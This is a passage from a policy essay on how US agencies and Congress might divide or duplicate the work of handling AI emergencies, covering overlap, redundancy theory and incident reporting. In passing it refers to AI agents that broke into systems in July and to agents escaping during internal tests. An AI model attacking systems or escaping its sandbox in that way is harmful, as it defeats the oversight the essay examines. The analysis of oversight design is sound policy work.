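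An earlier bill would also have given the Department of Energy a large role. The Department of Energy AI Act, which lapsed with the last Congress, would have provided the department with $2.4 billion a year for AI over five years, according to the summary in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). The money was for developing AI as well as evaluating its risks, but the annual amount was almost 90 times what the administration has requested for CAISI in 2027.

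Hawley and Blumenthal's bill leaves the permanent arrangement open. The Department of Energy would have to recommend one to Congress within 360 days, and its recommendation could include a new office, a new agency or more money. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. It is sensible to try the work in an existing department before deciding where it belongs, but a department asked whether Congress should create a rival has an obvious interest in the answer. By September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote, citing the summer's "rogue AI agent swarms" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

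Most of this competition is over testing models and regulating companies. There is much less interest in taking charge at the laboratory, which nobody did in July. A new body would probably face conflict over its everyday work but find few volunteers for its emergency work.

### Committees with overlapping claims

Committee jurisdiction in Congress can also influence which agency a bill relies on. The U.S. House of Representatives sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, each to consider only the provisions within its jurisdiction. The Speaker decides how long the second committee may take. Because the Science Committee oversees NIST, a bill that relied heavily on CAISI would probably give that committee a larger share of the work. Sponsors who want to move quickly therefore have a reason to leave out CAISI, even though it has the experts.

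Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, although a different committee oversees the Energy Department. Each committee finds it easiest to give new work to the agencies it already supervises, so Congress can easily create several AI programmes without planning them together.

Some Democrats want a committee devoted to AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona made a similar request, and his office's list of subjects for it includes national security, jobs, children, elections and AI's electricity use. Solender reported that Ted Lieu had privately suggested a select committee in the House if the Democrats won control, which they did in November.

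After the election, Senate Democrats were debating how to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026). In a letter of 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for majority leader to consider a select committee that would "complement" the existing ones. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, replied with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee. He would also strengthen the existing committees' oversight of AI, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026).

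An AI committee's effect on disputes over jurisdiction in Congress would depend on its powers. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can write bills, while its Special Committee on Aging mainly investigates and holds hearings. An AI committee limited to investigations and hearings might question officials well, but they would have to answer to it in addition to the existing committees. One that wrote bills could combine competing proposals if the chairs of existing committees gave up some control. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. Answering to even a tenth as many would leave an AI emergency office less time to rehearse its response to emergencies.

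### Whether a new body would settle the dispute

A new body settles a dispute over who handles a task only if the law or the president takes that task away from everyone else. The FRONTIER Act is meant to do this only for emergency orders. It doesn't specify who should lead engineers into a laboratory, brief hospitals or combine what the FBI and CISA have learned. The Under Secretary could become a sixth claimant to those tasks.

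The Department of Homeland Security had the same problem at a larger scale. The law that created it in November 2002 moved 22 agencies into the department and gave it the job of combining intelligence about terrorist threats. But the FBI and CIA stayed outside it, and in January 2003 President Bush announced a separate centre, under the director of central intelligence, to do much the same job, so it was still not settled who would combine the warnings.

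A reorganisation may also have motives beyond its stated purpose. In *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006), Dara Cohen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Barry Weingast argue that Bush supported such a large department partly to advance domestic policies that had little to do with security. The reorganisation gave agencies new security duties without matching budgets, so they had to take staff and money from their older work. The Coast Guard, for example, also rescues sailors and responds to oil spills. Such a motive is hard to prove, and Bush was also under strong pressure to be seen acting after the attacks. But it is still useful to ask of any AI bill what existing work would shrink to staff and fund the new body. If Commerce reassigned CAISI's testers to write the FRONTIER Act's rules, the government would test fewer models without anyone having voted for that.

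A legislature may also divide work on purpose. *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting 2002) models a legislature that cannot see its agencies' choices and has to judge them from unreliable results. It keeps some control by deciding which agency gets which task. Members of Congress who distrust the Commerce Department's closeness to business could reasonably want the Energy Department to test the same AI models, even if it looks wasteful.

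### The argument for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau's classic defence of overlap, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), opens with an airliner that landed safely after trouble with its rudder. The pilot explained that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. An airliner is reliable because it has more parts than it needs, and some can take over the work of others.

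Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) traces the idea of useful backup to the mathematician John von Neumann's work on electronic components that sometimes fail. Adding spare components is usually much cheaper than making every component perfect. Landau thought public administrators too often treated overlap as waste. Acquisition Talk's example is the Pentagon's budgeting system under Robert McNamara in the 1960s, which tried to replace duplicates, such as separate Navy and Air Force fighter aircraft, with a single best design. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau warned that in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected".

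The July break-in supports his view. Hugging Face detected an attack that OpenAI had missed, because Hugging Face was watching different computers. Outside investigators corrected early accounts of why the agents had attacked. But overlap failed inside OpenAI because two teams each saw part of the problem and never compared what they knew.

### What a second body adds

An invented example shows how much depends on whether two bodies fail for the same reasons. Suppose each body misses 20% of real emergencies. If their failures are independent, both miss:

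0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

Two government bodies would often fail together, however, because both rely on information from AI companies. Suppose half of each body's misses happen because the same company data are missing. Both then miss 10% of emergencies for that reason. In the other 90%, each misses one in nine for reasons of its own, so the share that both miss is:

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 11%

The second body has cut the misses from 20% to 11%, not to the 4% expected if the two bodies' misses were independent. A third would reduce them only to about 10%, because adding bodies doesn't help when none of them has the necessary data.

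A reporting law that supplied all the missing data would help as much as the second body, since a single body with complete data would also miss 11% of emergencies. If there were two bodies and each had complete data, both would miss only about 1% of emergencies. No real law would work that well, because companies cannot report what they haven't noticed. Still, Congress would get much more from a second body if it also fixed reporting.

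More watchers also raise more false alarms. If two bodies each independently react to 5% of harmless reports, at least one of them reacts to 9.75%. The table assumes 1,000 reports a year, of which 10 concern real emergencies.

| Arrangement | Real emergencies caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 harmless reports |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 8.0 | 49.5 |
| Either of two can raise the alarm; independent misses | 9.6 | 96.5 |
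| Either of two can raise the alarm; half of misses shared | 8.9 | 96.5 |
| Both must agree; half of misses shared | 7.1 | 2.5 |

If the two bodies share half their misses, the second catches roughly one more emergency a year and adds 47 false alarms. That is a good trade-off if a false alarm means an engineer spends an afternoon checking logs, but a very bad one if it means shutting down a model that hospitals use. Requiring both bodies to agree almost eliminates false alarms but misses nearly three in ten real emergencies. Either body should therefore be able to start an inquiry on its own, but a shutdown needs a different rule.

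### How a backup can make things worse

The example assumes that each body works as hard with a partner as without one. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) drops that assumption. A politician in the model decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies, which may want different policies from the politician, decide how hard to work. Extra agencies can help when none shares the politician's aims. They help less when even one agency wants roughly what the politician wants, and several agencies can then do worse than one because each leaves the effort to the others.

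In the example with shared data, the two bodies could cancel the whole benefit of having a backup by relaxing. If each became careless enough to miss 40% of emergencies instead of 20%, they would both miss the same 20% of emergencies, as many as one careful body would miss alone.

Ting's result suggests that the value of a second body depends on the AI task. Commerce also promotes American business, so a second body with other priorities would be a real hedge. A second testing team with the same aims as CAISI's would be less valuable, especially if each team assumed the other had run the difficult tests.

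Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, took the argument further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which describes several ways in which adding guards might not make a nuclear site safer. One cause can defeat all the guards at once. Guards can shirk because they expect others to act, and people can take greater risks because they feel well protected. An added guard may also steal from the site.

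All of these could happen with AI. Two agencies that used the same AI model to read agents' records might make the same mistake. An AI company might run a more dangerous test because the government was also watching. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to switch off safeguards and rely on its sandboxes, but its decision shows how a company can trust one protection enough to remove another.

Sagan's warning that a guard may turn thief applies most directly to model weights. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Department of Energy demand them, and the Federation of American Scientists wants its proposed centre to be able to run models. If two agencies each had an independent 1% chance of losing their copy in a year, the chance that at least one did would be almost 2%. Two groups of testers could avoid this added risk by sharing one secure copy, perhaps at a national laboratory.

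### Which jobs to share

Overlap helps most with receiving warnings and diagnosing the cause, as long as the bodies have different sources. CISA hears mainly from victims and CAISI works mainly with developers, so they are better backups for each other than two offices reading the same company report. They would need a routine for comparing what they hear. A second team can also check the first team's diagnosis, but in the first hours the two might compete for the same few company engineers. Officials could reduce this problem by having the teams share records and interviews but reach their conclusions separately.

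Overlap does the most harm when agencies issue orders. The FBI might want a company to leave some AI agents running so that it can trace who controls them, while CISA wants them shut down before they reach another victim. Both positions are reasonable, but a company that receives both orders may wait for its lawyers' advice before acting. A second agency with the power to shut down models would also raise its own false alarms. One official should decide after hearing from the agencies involved, and a named deputy should take over if that official is unreachable. This provides a backup while the company still takes orders from only one person at a time.

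Public advice can conflict in the same way. If Homeland Security tells hospitals to disconnect an AI system and the health department tells them to keep it running, hospital managers have to guess which is right, and people may trust neither agency next time. Agencies can argue over a warning before it goes out, but one of them should issue it and the rest should repeat it. A single decision-maker should also choose the lead agency and coordinate the response, because two coordinators would soon need someone else to settle their disagreements.

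Dividing the jobs this way doesn't require a merger. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argue that governments can often keep the benefits of overlapping agencies and reduce the costs with better coordination. They discuss four kinds of tool, each of which has a use in an AI emergency:

- **Consultation.** The testers and the cyber agency get a quick hearing before any shutdown order.
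- **Agreements between agencies.** CISA and CAISI sign a memorandum saying which reports they will pass to each other, and how fast.
- **Joint policymaking.** Commerce and Homeland Security write one definition of an AI incident and one reporting form.
- **Management by the White House.** The president's staff settle disputes and check that agencies keep their agreements.

These tools cost little, but agencies mostly use them to make rules, which takes months. An official also usually cannot go to court to enforce a memorandum with another department. NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published joint advice on rogue agents in October, so they can cooperate on guidance. Only an exercise or an emergency will show whether they would cooperate at short notice.

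### One incident, several reports

Companies already face overlapping demands for incident reports, and the bills in Congress would add more. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

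U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, and the AI Kill Switch Act has a 15-day deadline. If Congress passed all three bills, a company could owe the same department two reports on different dates and have a third deadline under Homeland Security's rules.

A company operating internationally may also have to report to California, New York, Illinois, the European Union's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in Europe. Each law defines an incident differently, so lawyers may need to check each definition against facts that engineers are still discovering. In a small company, the same few people may be trying to contain the model and answer the lawyers' questions.

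Evidence from public-private partnerships in China suggests that bureaucratic redundancy has real costs. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, found that contractors' costs of complying with regulations rose with redundancy, though not linearly. Building contracts are a loose comparison for an AI emergency, where time in the first few days is scarcer than money.

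The FRONTIER Act would remove some of this duplication by stopping states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk incident reporting duties on AI developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports instead, so a second office could read them without developers having to file twice. But attorneys general are lawyers who can sue, whereas California's reports now go to emergency managers. If the Under Secretary's new office were short of staff, the country would have given up a working backup, possibly before a replacement existed. Congress could avoid this by letting state emergency offices receive the federal reports too.

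A single reporting portal would extend the same idea. A developer would file one report, and the system would send the relevant parts to Commerce, CISA, the FBI and any state or foreign authority entitled to them. Cyber officials have wanted something similar for years. In 2023 a federal council led by Homeland Security counted 45 cyber reporting requirements across 22 agencies. It recommended common definitions and forms, and a study of a single portal. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several of its cybersecurity and data protection laws.

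A portal would replace many reports with a single system whose failure could affect every agency. If its form had no question about AI agents escaping during internal tests, every agency could miss the same incident. Hackers would also want to break into a collection of reports about unrepaired flaws in AI systems, and companies might write less if they expected dozens of offices to read their reports. The FRONTIER Act would limit its reports to staff with a specific need to know, which would protect secrets but could keep a report from the agency that would recognise the problem. The government could send each recipient only the information it needed and keep separate channels, including a phone line, for victims and company employees.

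If several agencies receive the same report, each may also assume that another is handling it, as Ting's model would predict. The portal should therefore assign every urgent report to one named duty officer. If that officer does not acknowledge it within, say, 30 minutes, the portal should pass it to a named officer at a second agency and tell the company whom to call.
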